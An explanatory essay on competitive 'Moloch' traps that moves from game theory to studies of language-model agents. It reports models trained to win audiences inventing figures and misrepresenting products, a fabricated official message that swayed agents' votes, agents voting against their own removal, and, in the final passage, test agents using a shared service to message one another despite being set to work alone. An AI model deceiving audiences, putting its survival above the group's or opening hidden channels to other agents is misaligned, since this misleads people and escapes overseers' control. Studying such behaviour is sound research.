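In *Moloch*, an entry on the research site Alignment Forum, Ruby and Ravid give the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another. The total grant money stays the same, so they all lose time and none gains funding.

Suppose several laboratories compete for a grant worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of everything they spend on applications. A laboratory that spends x, while the others together spend S, can expect on average

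V · x/(x + S) − x.

One more euro of spending raises the first term by V · S/(x + S)² and costs one euro. The laboratory therefore does best to spend until V · S/(x + S)² equals 1. If n equal rivals all do this, S is (n − 1)x, so each spends x = (n − 1)V/n² and keeps V/n² on average. The table shows the results for a grant of 100, in thousands of euros.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps on average |
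|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Four rivals together spend three quarters of the grant's value competing for it. If all four halved their spending to 9.375, each would still win one time in four but would keep 15.625 on average. If none spent anything and the funder drew lots, each would keep 25 on average.

An agreement to halve spending would not last without enforcement. If three laboratories kept to it, the fourth would do best to spend about 24.9. It could then expect to keep 22.1, while the other three kept 8.3 each. Ruby and Ravid make the same point about scientists who promise to limit their time on applications. A laboratory that halves its spending while the others do not keeps 4.9 instead of 6.25.

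Unlike the taking game, the contest has no dominant choice, because the best amount to spend depends on what the others spend. If the others spend a total of 100 or more, the best choice is to stay out. Since a laboratory can always stay out and keep its money, none expects to lose money.

A little goodwill would barely help in this contest, although Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if we assume people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. If each laboratory counted a rival's loss as 5 per cent as important as its own, spending would fall by 5 per cent and each would keep about 7.2. To halve spending, each would have to count a rival's loss as half as important as its own.

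Whether this competition is a collective failure depends on whether anyone else receives what the competitors give up. Time spent on a losing application is mostly wasted. But if four shops compete by cutting prices, their customers receive what the shops give up, and total welfare need not fall. The German petrol stations whose margins rose had apparently avoided this kind of price competition, at drivers' expense.

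### Selection without choice

The laboratories calculate what to spend, but the same trap can arise without calculation. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* points out that Alexander described an ongoing process in which competitors die out and are replaced. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has none of these features, so the post proposes an evolutionary model. In a large population, each individual either always cooperates or always defects. Individuals meet in random pairs, play the prisoner's dilemma, and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Under the replicator equation, which describes such populations, a type's share of the population grows if its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below.

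The taking game makes the calculation easy. Let p be the share of individuals that refrain from taking. A refrainer loses h whenever it meets a taker, so its average payoff is −(1 − p)h. A taker meets other takers just as often but also gains g each time, so its average payoff is g − (1 − p)h. Takers are always ahead by g, and the share of refrainers changes at the rate

−g · p(1 − p).

This is negative unless p is 0 or 1, so a population made up entirely of refrainers lasts only until the first taker appears. As takers replace refrainers, the average payoff, −(1 − p)(h − g), falls from 0 to −3 with the earlier numbers. Takers always do better than refrainers, but the payoffs of both types keep falling. In the end everyone is a taker and all payoffs are equal again, though no individual has changed its behaviour.

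This model fits the rats, the cancer cells and the firms that fail because they pay fair wages. It fits an arms race between two countries less well, because governments can foresee the result and because neither country dies out and is replaced by the other's offspring. According to the post, no single model covers all of Alexander's examples.

The bleak result also depends on individuals meeting at random. Suppose an individual meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Refrainers do better than takers when r exceeds g/h, or 0.4, which is also the threshold at which retaliation deters taking in the repeated game. In a discussion below the post, its author agrees that memory of past games and spatial structure can both sustain cooperation.

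### Why so much value survives

In *Perfect Competition*, a reply to Alexander, Mowshowitz starts by observing that perfect competition would destroy everything except what the competitors compete on. Plenty of other value remains, so competition cannot be perfect. Economists call a market perfectly competitive when it has many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, and free entry and exit. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and sellers have nothing to spare for any other purpose. Mowshowitz argues that no real market fully meets these conditions. He disputes even the farmers' market, a common example of near-perfect competition.

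A firm with loyal customers or money in the bank can go on paying decent wages for years after a rival stops, which weakens the first and fourth premises. Mowshowitz calls this leeway "slack".

The observation does not settle the matter, because Alexander also expected value to survive for a while. In Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, life is still tolerable because there are spare resources, physical limits restrict how much competitors gain from cruelty, and competitors often pursue things people want. Alexander thought that advancing technology would undermine all three, and that only coordination might last. He and Mowshowitz therefore both expect much value to remain today, but they disagree about whether it will last.

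Mowshowitz offers a better explanation of why competition has not destroyed everything people value over thousands of years. He argues that a system without slack is fragile. People who can attend only to their next move stop raising children, maintaining infrastructure and defending norms, until a shock brings down the whole order and a new one begins. This protection is grim, because value returns only after a collapse, and Mowshowitz concedes that it may fail in a technologically advanced future where shocks no longer happen.

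He also describes markets that are worse than perfect competition because the competitors cannot easily leave. Ride-hailing firms that have paid heavily to enter the market, for example, may keep losing money in the hope of outlasting the others. This cannot happen in the contest above, because every laboratory can leave without losing anything.

Alexander later wrote about slack himself in *Studies On Slack*, on Slate Star Codex. He imagines animals that can evolve eyes only in three steps, where each part requires 1 per cent more food and none works without the others. If competition is intense enough, any animal with only the first part dies, so the species never evolves eyes, even though they would give it a great competitive advantage. But an animal that relaxes on its own loses to the rest. Alexander thinks a group can give its members slack if it has binding rules and competes with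 other groups. A university that grants tenure, for instance, frees its researchers from having to publish every year, and may produce better research as a result.

Competition between groups does not guarantee that members of a group will treat one another more kindly. Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists split insects into groups, killed off any group that grew too large, and moved the small ones to better conditions. They hoped to breed insects that would have fewer young, but instead they got insects that ate one another's young, which also kept the groups small.

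### Is it really sacrifice?

Some people who accept the argument dislike the name. Yoav Ravid, an editor of the Alignment Forum entry, has looked for a replacement because talk of a biblical god confuses newcomers. His suggestions include "mutual sacrifice trap", "mutual sacrifice equilibrium" and "sacrifice race". One objection is that sacrifice is knowing and deliberate, whereas competitors in such a race often don't realise what they are doing. On this view, understanding the pattern is often the first step towards escaping it.

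The objection is right about the evolutionary model, in which individuals choose nothing, but less convincing about the contest. Each laboratory knows what it spends and could work out the whole table above without gaining any reason to spend less. Alexander had written, in a passage reproduced in Moontower's *Notes From Moloch*, that competitors can know they will all be worse off and still be unable to avoid it without enough coordination. "Mutual sacrifice" is therefore a fair description of races whose competitors can see what they are giving up, while "race to the bottom" is more accurate for blind selection.

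### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both old by late 2026. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source text.

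For each source text, the model wrote two versions. Twenty readers, simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on both and chose one. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model on the version that most readers preferred and discarded the other. In the second, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. This is close to the evolutionary reading, since the winning messages shape the next version of the model. Both methods reward a false claim only if it helps a message win.

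El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on new source texts, and used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for unwanted content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50 per cent, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Content checked for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
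| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
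| | | Encouraging harm | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Unwanted content rose in nine of the ten comparisons, and it also rose with rejection fine-tuning. Most of the increases are small. The paper's summary reports a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, which is about three more pitches in a thousand. Its most striking figure, 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. One reader at Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of such numbers. The summary also groups Llama's gain of 4.9 points in elections with increases in disinformation and populism that don't belong with it, because they come from Qwen, trained by the other method.

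"Disinformation" is a strong word for what El and Zou measured. Their check flags any message containing a figure that is missing from the source text, so it would also flag a true figure that the model remembered from elsewhere. Some figures were invented, though. For example, one trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The check for populism is based on charged phrases such as "take back", which many human candidates also use.

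The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of personality, the trained models won by similar or larger margins, but the harm was less consistent. Misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent on average and populist language by 19 per cent, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not rise on average, and encouragement of harm fell slightly. Larger gains did not reliably come with more deception. Qwen gained half a point in sales with the readers described by personality while misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent, and almost eight points with the other readers while misrepresentation rose by 6 per cent, well within the variation between repeated checks.

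It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the audience's preferences. El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones but do not report a model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could be a side effect of training a model on its own writing.

El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people by showing human participants pairs of sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), close to the result with simulated readers. But the test covered only sales, and participants only said which pitch made them more likely to buy. They never received a product that failed to match its description. The experiment therefore leaves out much of what protects honesty in ordinary trade, where a shop may lose customers who feel cheated. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could spot and penalise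 invented claims.

Even taken at face value, the experiment supports only part of Alexander's argument. It suggests that some honesty can be traded for success (the second premise) and that training will lead to this trade (the third). It does not test whether honest competitors disappear. The return to equal standing follows from symmetry, because two sellers that use the same trained model would each win half the customers, as they did before, but would make more false claims. Those claims mostly harm buyers, voters and readers, as El and Zou point out. The sellers may give up some honesty that they valued, but much of the loss is an imposed sacrifice that falls on people outside the competition.

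One rule against such a race comes from OpenAI, which refused to let El and Zou train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through its service, although it allowed the same training for sales and social media. The rule binds every campaign that uses the service, which no promise between rival candidates could do. But a campaign can still train an open model such as Qwen or Llama on its own computers, as El and Zou did.

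## Groups that give up one of their members

A race harms all the competitors, but a group that votes can put the whole loss on one member. Suppose five agents share an income of 100 equally, and a majority can expel anyone. If four of them expel the fifth, each of the four gets 25 instead of 20, and the fifth loses its 20. Total welfare stays the same. But the next day, by the same reasoning, three of the four could expel the other and get about 33 each. An agent voting for an expulsion therefore has to consider who would be expelled next.

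### Who would be next?

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) presents a theory of how groups expel members. Each member has some amount of power, and members who together hold more than half of the total can expel the rest. Those who remain share the group's resources according to their power, so each wants the others who remain to have as little power as possible. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the survivors of one expulsion can carry out another.

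In one of the paper's examples, three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Expelling an agent takes more than half of the total power of 12, which any two agents have together but none has alone. If the agents with 4 and 5 expelled the agent with 3, the agent with 5 would hold more than half of the remaining 9 and could expel its partner. The agent with 4 foresees this and refuses to join. In every other pair, the stronger agent could also expel the weaker one, so no pair forms and all three survive.

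If a fourth agent with a power of 10 joins, the total is 22, and an expulsion takes more than 11. The strongest agent can't expel anyone alone, and nobody will join it, because it would hold more than half of the power in any smaller group that included it. The other three hold 12 between them and already know that they are safe with one another, so they expel the strongest agent.

Strength is therefore dangerous to an agent over a certain range. With a power of 13, the fourth agent would outweigh the other three together and could expel them all. If it reduced its own power from 10 to 4.5, it would survive, because the agents with 3 and 4 would rather keep it than the agent with 5.

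Acemoglu and his colleagues show that when members' powers are nearly equal, only groups of certain sizes are stable (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on), so a group of five would shrink to three. The result changes if each agent has exactly one vote. Two agents then cannot expel each other, so in a group of three, any two can expel the third without fear of being expelled next. In a group of four, an expulsion would leave three, one of whom would be expelled next. If that agent can foresee this, it refuses to support the first expulsion, and the four stay together. A group of five would therefore expel one member and stop at four.

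The fear of being given up next protects a group's members from one another. It can also make it harder for the group to give up one member when that is necessary to save the rest.

### A lake that can feed four

Gregory Rehm of Meta created such a case in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, published in September 2026. Five language-model agents with one vote each share a lake for 12 rounds. In his simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, the fish that remain after each round's catch double in number, up to the most that the lake can hold:

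next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch)).

A full lake can therefore lose half its fish every round and fill up again. Each agent needs 7 fish per round, so five need 35. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good.

Rehm used three levels of scarcity. In the abundant setting, the lake always holds 100 fish and yields 50 per round, which would feed seven agents. In the tight setting, its capacity falls to 65 and the yield to 32.5, but five agents can still survive if they save enough from the early rounds. In the fatal setting, the capacity falls from 100 to 85, 70 and finally 56, where the yield of 28 feeds exactly four agents.

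The equation also shows that the longer the group waits, the more agents it must remove. A stock recovers only if the agents take no more than half of it, so the lake must hold 14 fish for each agent. With 56 fish, removing one of the five agents is enough. If all five stay and take their 35 fish, the remaining 21 double to 42, which can support three agents. After another such round, the lake holds 14 fish and can support one.

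In the Exclusion game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), every agent must name another for removal in each round, and the players win only if enough of them are removed in time. Rehm's agents, by contrast, did not have to remove anyone. After fishing, they talked and could propose laws, each written as a short computer program. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings among agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. The software tested each proposal on a copy of the game and returned faulty ones for repair. Voters then saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that won a majority ran again in every later round until the agents repealed it.

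Rehm ran each setting 40 times, five times with each of eight models, with the same model playing all five agents in a run. He counted a run as a success if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. A member that the others had removed did not count as starved. The last column of the table gives the average number of agents still in the game after round 12, counting runs that ended early as zero.

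| Setting | Successful runs, of 40 | Members left, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant, no laws | 21 | 3.12 |
| Abundant, laws | 30 | 3.98 |
| Tight, no laws | 2 | 0.53 |
| Tight, laws | 2 | 0.62 |
| Fatal, no laws | 0 | 0.45 |
| Fatal, laws | 1 | 0.45 |
| Fatal, laws and extended reasoning | 11 | 0.82 |
| Fatal, laws made by one dictator | 6 | 0.47 |
| Fatal, laws and a reserve of 100 fish | 11 | 1.40 |

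Self-government seems to help when food is plentiful, but the benefit is unproven. The success rate rises from 52.5 to 75 per cent, with a p-value of 0.035, which means that chance alone would produce so large a gap about one time in thirty. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which raises the odds that at least one would look impressive by luck, and after the usual correction the p-value is 0.21. The effect also varied between models. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents went from no successes in five runs to four, while groups of Mistral Small 4 agents did worse with laws than without.

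In the other two settings, laws made almost no difference. Groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents, for example, lasted seven rounds in all five fatal runs without laws and all five basic fatal runs with laws. This is close to what the equation predicts for agents that take what they need and change nothing. Such agents would eat well for five rounds and find 14 fish in the sixth.

### Often proposed, rarely passed

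Across the three settings, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals, about one in five of which would have removed a member.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim's name on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, with no victim yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Of 701 removal laws, 689 named no agent. They set a rule instead, such as keeping only as many members as the lake could feed. A trial run then showed which agents the rule would remove, so a victim's name could still appear on the ballot. Sometimes the rule would remove the agent that had written it. In the fatal setting without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own removal laws 66 per cent of the time when the trial run removed only others, and 19 per cent of the time when it removed the author. For Qwen 3.5 122B,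 the figures were 85 and 3 per cent.

Self-protection explains only part of the resistance. In the fatal setting, agents that a law would remove voted for it 6 per cent of the time, and agents that it would spare voted for it only 18 per cent of the time. The five-agent version of the coalition model predicts that the four safe agents will vote yes. The spared agents may have feared being next, disliked harming a peer, or not seen that removal was necessary, but their votes alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

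Only two laws that named a victim passed under ordinary voting in the fatal setting, both in groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. The first removed one agent from a group that had already lost another to starvation. The second removed four of the five members, including its author. Three of those four voted for it, while the fourth and the only agent it would spare voted against. That group was the only success in its row of the table, with one agent left in the lake.

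The law's author had described it as a fair lottery, but its code ranked the members by length of service. If all five had been there from the start, they tied, and the survivor was the agent listed first. One survivor was the correct number, because the law applied only when the lake held fewer than 28 fish, too few to support two agents. If the group had acted while the lake was full, it would have needed to lose only one member.

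In the rest of the data, too, groups that removed a member early succeeded more often than those that did so late. All seven groups that first removed a member in rounds 0 to 2 succeeded (Rehm numbers the rounds from 0), compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later. The equation would predict this, but thirteen groups is a small sample, and groups that legislate early may also be better in other ways.

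### A dictator, more thought and a full treasury

Rehm tested whether groups did better without a vote by letting one agent enact any valid law alone, while the software blocked any law that would remove that agent. The dictators enacted all 32 of the removal laws in these runs, whereas voters had passed 5 of 147. Six of the 40 groups succeeded, compared with one in 40 under voting, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Four of the six were groups of Qwen 3.5 122B agents and the other two were groups of Sonnet 4.5 agents. The dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than majorities did, so the effects of concentrated power and fewer laws can't be separated.

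Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking at length before it proposes or votes, had a larger effect. Eleven groups succeeded, all by removing members. Voters passed 30 per cent of proposed removal laws instead of 3 per cent, but they also became more willing to pass every other kind of law, and the average group enacted about eleven laws instead of four. The increase in removal laws came largely from GPT-5.4 Nano, which had made only nine proposals of any sort in 15 ordinary runs. With extended reasoning, its groups passed 29 removal laws in five runs, although these removed only seven agents.

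A reserve of fish led to eleven successes, the same number as more thought, but it kept more members alive, with an average of 1.40 per group against 0.82. Rehm put 100 units into the treasury, which the agents could use only by passing a law to distribute them. Once the lake has shrunk to 56, five agents are together 7 fish short each round, or 63 over the nine remaining rounds, so the reserve was more than enough. Proposals to remove members became rare, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Even with enough for everyone, 29 groups failed, because an agent still had to draft a workable law and the others had to pass it in time. All the successes came from three of the eight models.

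### Now or later

Removal laws passed more often when they had no immediate victim. Such a law might require the removal of any agent that could not feed itself if the stock fell below some level. When the lake's stock was above that level, the trial run removed nobody, and no name appeared on the ballot.

To test whether this made the difference, Rehm took a law of this type from one of the runs and changed the stock level at which it took effect. One version removed an agent at once, and voters saw its name. The other would remove an agent only if the stock fell to 10. Voters approved the first on 8.3 per cent of ballots and the second on 54.7 per cent. He also wrote versions that helped the same agent instead, and these won 60.1 and 63.0 per cent respectively. Approval was therefore about 52 percentage points lower for removing an agent than for helping it when the removal was immediate,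 but only 8 points lower when the removal lay in the future.

Most voters noticed the removal. Two thirds of those who considered the deferred version described the removal in their written reasons, and four fifths did so when they saw the program code instead of a summary. Every Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B voter that described it also approved it. GPT-5.4 Nano described it in 95 per cent of its reasons but almost never approved it.

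A follow-up experiment separated the delay from the name.

| | Removal at once | Removal later |
|---|---|---|
| Victim not named | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Victim named | 9.3% | 33.0% |

Delay had a larger effect on approval than naming the victim, which mattered mainly when the victim was the voter. For deferred removals, naming the victim cut approval from 54 to 15 per cent among voters who were themselves the victim, but only from 56 to 51 per cent among other voters.

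Rehm concludes that the agents' decisions depend more on the form of the choice than on their ethical beliefs. The effect of naming the victim supports him, since the law would do the same thing with or without the name. The effect of delay is less clear, because a deferred removal may never happen. In the runs, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim, but only 24 of the 66 deferred ones. An agent can therefore reasonably accept a small risk of removal in the future while refusing certain removal today.

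The version that voters accepted is harder to defend, because it would have removed a member when it was too late to save anyone. At a stock of 10, the lake can no longer support even one agent. An agent without savings would take its 7 fish, the remaining 3 would double to 6, and the agent would starve in the next round.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. The almost 2,400 ballots in the first experiment came from only eight models, and two of these tend to give the same answer every time. Seven of the eight approved the deferred version more often, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure, but its size depends on which models one includes.

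### What a short note can change

In another experiment, Rehm had agents vote on a law that would remove exactly one agent, and varied only whether that was the voter or somebody else. The ballot explained how much food there was. He also tested several notes, each placed at the top of the instructions. With no note, agents accepted their own removal on 4 per cent of ballots under abundance, 8 per cent in the tight setting and 34 per cent in the fatal one, where their removal would save the others.

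A note about duty to the community raised that last figure to 91 per cent, and a note about self-interest cut it to 2.5 per cent. Each figure is based on 80 ballots. Each note is a short paragraph that comes close to telling the agent how to vote, though Rehm describes the change as a single sentence of framing. The communal note praises hard choices, including the sacrifice of one's own welfare, and promises the community's survival as the reward. The selfish note warns against proposals that would remove the reader. Rehm calls the effect of the communal note an upper bound. The experiment shows that these agents follow instructions about whom to serve, even when that leads to their own removal. It is weaker evidence that they have no inclination of their own, since their answers without a note varied sensibly with the food supply.

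The notes' effect depended on whether the agent itself or another agent would be removed. Averaged over the three settings, the communal note raised agents' acceptance of their own removal by 36 points and of another agent's removal by 6. The selfish note lowered acceptance of their own removal by 14 points and raised acceptance of another agent's by 13.

Two further notes to voters had effects that Rehm finds surprising. Telling voters that another agent would not survive its removal reduced approval by 10 points, while telling them that removal required a documented offence, public evidence and a prior warning reduced it by 28. He infers that the agents care more about procedure than about a peer's death. But the note about procedure gave voters a rule that the law on the ballot broke, whereas the note about death only added a fact. An agent that simply obeys rules would vote against the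 law after reading the procedure note, without weighing procedure against a peer's death.

Voters could also be deceived. Rehm searched for a message that would change how Qwen 3.5 Flash voted on another version of this ballot, set in a lake with plenty of fish. The most effective message was a fake official correction. It falsely stated that food was fatally scarce, that the agent facing removal had consented, and that this agent would have support afterwards. This made a pointless removal look necessary, and approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37.

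### Discussion among bystanders

The reluctance of Rehm's voters seems to conflict with an earlier result. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found that discussion makes language models more accepting of harm to one person for the benefit of several. They gave six models classic moral dilemmas and asked them to rate how acceptable a decision was from 1 to 7. A model either answered alone or was run as two or three copies, which talked for six rounds and tried to agree before each gave a private rating.

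After discussion, the groups gave higher ratings to decisions that harmed someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. The odds that a rating would exceed any given point on the scale rose by about 80 per cent. Ratings increased for all six models, although for GPT-4.1 the increase was clear only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as when flipping a switch would kill one person and save others.

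One of the published discussions shows how the shift can happen. A parent must hand over one of two children to a doctor who will kill the child, or the doctor will take both. The first agent rates handing over one child at 2. The second mentions the coercion and offers 3. The first finds this persuasive and moves to 4, the second moves to 5, and their ratings stay there. They thank each other for their insight, though neither has introduced a new fact. Some of the shift may be mutual politeness, since the agents were copies instructed to seek a consensus. Longer reflection may explain some of it too, since they had six rounds to think, while a model working alone answered once.

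People in groups also become more willing to sacrifice one for many, and research that Keshmirian and colleagues cite attributes this to closer attention to consequences. Their own explanation for the shift in the models is less settled. They used a questionnaire that separates two sides of utilitarian thinking, acceptance of harm as a means to an end and impartiality between people. Five of the six models became more accepting of such harm. The paper also reports that the groups became more impartial, but its figures for five of the six models indicate less impartiality.

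Both results can be true because the two studies put agents in different positions. An agent in a moral dilemma judges as a bystander. It loses nothing from the sacrifice and does not have to live in the group that made it. Rehm's voters could be the victims of the law they were voting on or of the next one, and this affected their votes. On the ballots with no note, averaged over the three settings, agents approved another agent's removal half the time and their own 15 per cent of the time.

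An agent can also rate a removal as more acceptable than before and still vote against it. Rehm asked voters whether they saw a moral cost, and they said yes on more than 90 per cent of the ballots under every note, whichever way they voted.

Rehm's agents also discussed their laws, and their approval might have been even lower without discussion, but he did not run the game without it. In a small pilot, he tested whether threats, rewards for silence or pressure not to criticise would change votes, and found no clear effect. Neither study ran a direct test, which would give the same group the same choice about strangers and about its own members, each with and without discussion.

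### Was it wrong to refuse?

The argument against the voters who refused to remove an agent in the fatal setting is that four agents could have survived all 12 rounds, while the groups ended with fewer than one survivor on average. If total welfare is the sum of the rounds each member survives, removing one agent at the start would have allowed the other four a total of 48. Groups with ordinary voting lasted 8.1 rounds on average, so their five members could have had at most about 40, even if nobody had starved before the end. These groups also failed in their purpose of keeping the community going. Removing an agent in the first rounds would have met the test for triage better than anything they did later.

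The refusal was still not Pareto-worse than such a removal, because the agent that had to go first would have lost several rounds of life and nothing in the game could have compensated it. Someone who thinks a group has no right to take those rounds from an innocent member can accept the whole calculation and still vote no.

The laws the voters actually had before them also help their case. Of the 118 removal laws that named victims in the fatal setting, 91 would have removed at least two members. Some based the choice of victims on position in a list. Agents also proposed removal laws in the abundant setting, where removing members would have saved nobody, and they passed three. A group that gives itself the power to remove members may use it badly, so it has good reason to be slow to do so. The same concern is behind rules that guarantee every member a minimum share.

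This defence is only partial, because the other 27 laws would each have removed just one agent, and voters passed only one of them. On the fixed ballots, the law also removed one agent, but the text stated that the lake could feed four agents and not five. Rehm's tables imply that, in the fatal setting with no added note, seven of the eight models approved the removal of another agent on 60 of 70 ballots. Four such voters would nearly always pass the law. These models were therefore willing to remove a peer when the need was plain. In the live game, nobody worked out for them how many agents the lake could feed, and by the time the shortage was obvious, removing one agent was no longer enough.

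The agents also had a better option than removing a member at the start. While the lake is shrinking, fish above the new capacity are lost anyway, so the agents can take 57.5, 50 and 42 in the first three rounds without reducing later catches. This is 44.5 more than five agents eat in those rounds. If they save the surplus to cover the later shortage of 7 per round, then run the lake down towards the end, all five eat for ten rounds and four eat for the last two. The agents then survive a combined 58 rounds, ten more than if they remove someone at once. This plan requires perfect restraint and bookkeeping from all five, and none of the groups that voted on their laws and started with an empty treasury managed to save everyone. But it shows that the worst mistake came before any vote on removal, in the early rounds, when the lake was full and the agents saved too little.

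It is uncertain how far these results apply beyond the lake. The paper has a single author and studies one resource in groups of five. Each combination of model and setting had only five runs, so the comparisons between models are very weak evidence. The eight models were mostly small or inexpensive, and none was among the strongest available when the paper appeared. Stronger models might do the arithmetic in the first round, which extended reasoning seems to have helped some of these models do. If so, they would have to choose between saving and removal while both were still possible.

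## Agents that give themselves up for the group

In the fishery, agents mostly voted against their own removal unless a note urged them to put the community first. But in July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own results, though no person had asked them to. This is odd in a trained agent because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever brings the agent reward, so it should weaken any willingness to give up that reward. Biologists long had the same difficulty explaining why animals risk their lives for others, since natural selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring.

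### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton resolved the difficulty in 1964 by following the gene instead of the animal. An animal's relatives carry many of the same genes. A gene that leads its carrier to help them can therefore spread even if the carrier has fewer offspring, as long as the relatives have enough extra ones. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours the help when

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipients gain, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely a recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

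Suppose a ground squirrel that sees a hawk can give an alarm call. The call draws the hawk's attention and reduces the caller's offspring by 0.2 on average, but the squirrels nearby gain one offspring between them. Selection favours calling if those squirrels are the caller's siblings, because rb is then 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 the caller loses. If they are its cousins, rb is only 0.125, so selection favours staying silent.

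The threshold of g/h in the evolutionary version of the taking game also follows from the rule, because an individual that refrains from taking gives up g and spares the other a loss of h.

The squirrel doesn't need to work any of this out, or even to recognise its relatives. If its neighbours are usually its siblings, a habit of calling whenever a hawk appears is enough. Such habits can misfire when circumstances change. A reed warbler feeds whatever chick begs in its nest, which is normally a good way to raise its own young, but it will also feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's eggs out.

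### Rewarding an agent for its team's result

Training adjusts the internal settings that all copies of a model share, based on the rewards the copies receive rather than on how many copies survive. So although the copies resemble identical twins, with a relatedness (r) of 1, this does not imply that they will readily give themselves up for one another.

Suppose one copy of an agent abandons its task so that another copy can finish a different one. If training rewards each copy only for its own result, the copy that gave up its task gets no reward, and abandoning a task to help another copy becomes less likely. The copy that benefited gets a reward, and what it did, such as asking for help, becomes more likely. This kind of training should therefore produce agents that ask for sacrifices but don't make them.

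A team reward changes this. OpenAI used one for OpenAI Five, a group of agents that it trained to play Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much each agent's reward depended on the team's average result instead of its own. If t is this setting, which lies between 0 and 1, the reward is

(1 − t) × own result + t × team average.

Now suppose that an agent in a team of n gives up c of its own result and that the others gain B in total. The part of its reward that depends on its own result falls by (1 − t)c. The team's total rises by B − c, so the average rises by (B − c)/n, and the part that depends on the average rises by t(B − c)/n. The sacrifice brings the agent more reward than holding back if

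t(B − c)/n > (1 − t)c, or equivalently t > nc/(nc + B − c).

In a team of five, if one agent gives up 1 and the others gain 2 between them, t must exceed 5/6, or about 0.83. The table gives the threshold for other cases in which the agent gives up 1.

| Agents in the team | Total gain to the others | t must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.51 |
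| 1,200 | 300 | 0.80 |

A fixed benefit raises the team average by less in a larger team, while the agent making the sacrifice still bears its full loss. Large teams therefore learn to make sacrifices only if t is very high or each sacrifice helps many members.

If the reward uses the team's total instead of its average, the condition becomes tB > c, which is Hamilton's rule with t in place of r. This condition gives the threshold of 10/11 in the game from Ivanov and colleagues, where agent B lost 10 and agent A gained 11 when B sacrificed instead of cooperating. If the reward uses the average, a t of 5/6 in a team of five makes each teammate's result count half as much as the agent's own, which is the weight Hamilton's rule gives a full sibling.

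These formulas describe what training rewards, but an agent may keep a habit in situations that don't reward it, as the warbler does. A model that learned to give up its own result under a team reward might still do so in a test that scores each agent separately.

### Volunteers and recruiters

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, on tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone on its own task with limited computation. Some tasks could not be solved by the permitted method, and agents stuck on them discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a service they all used.

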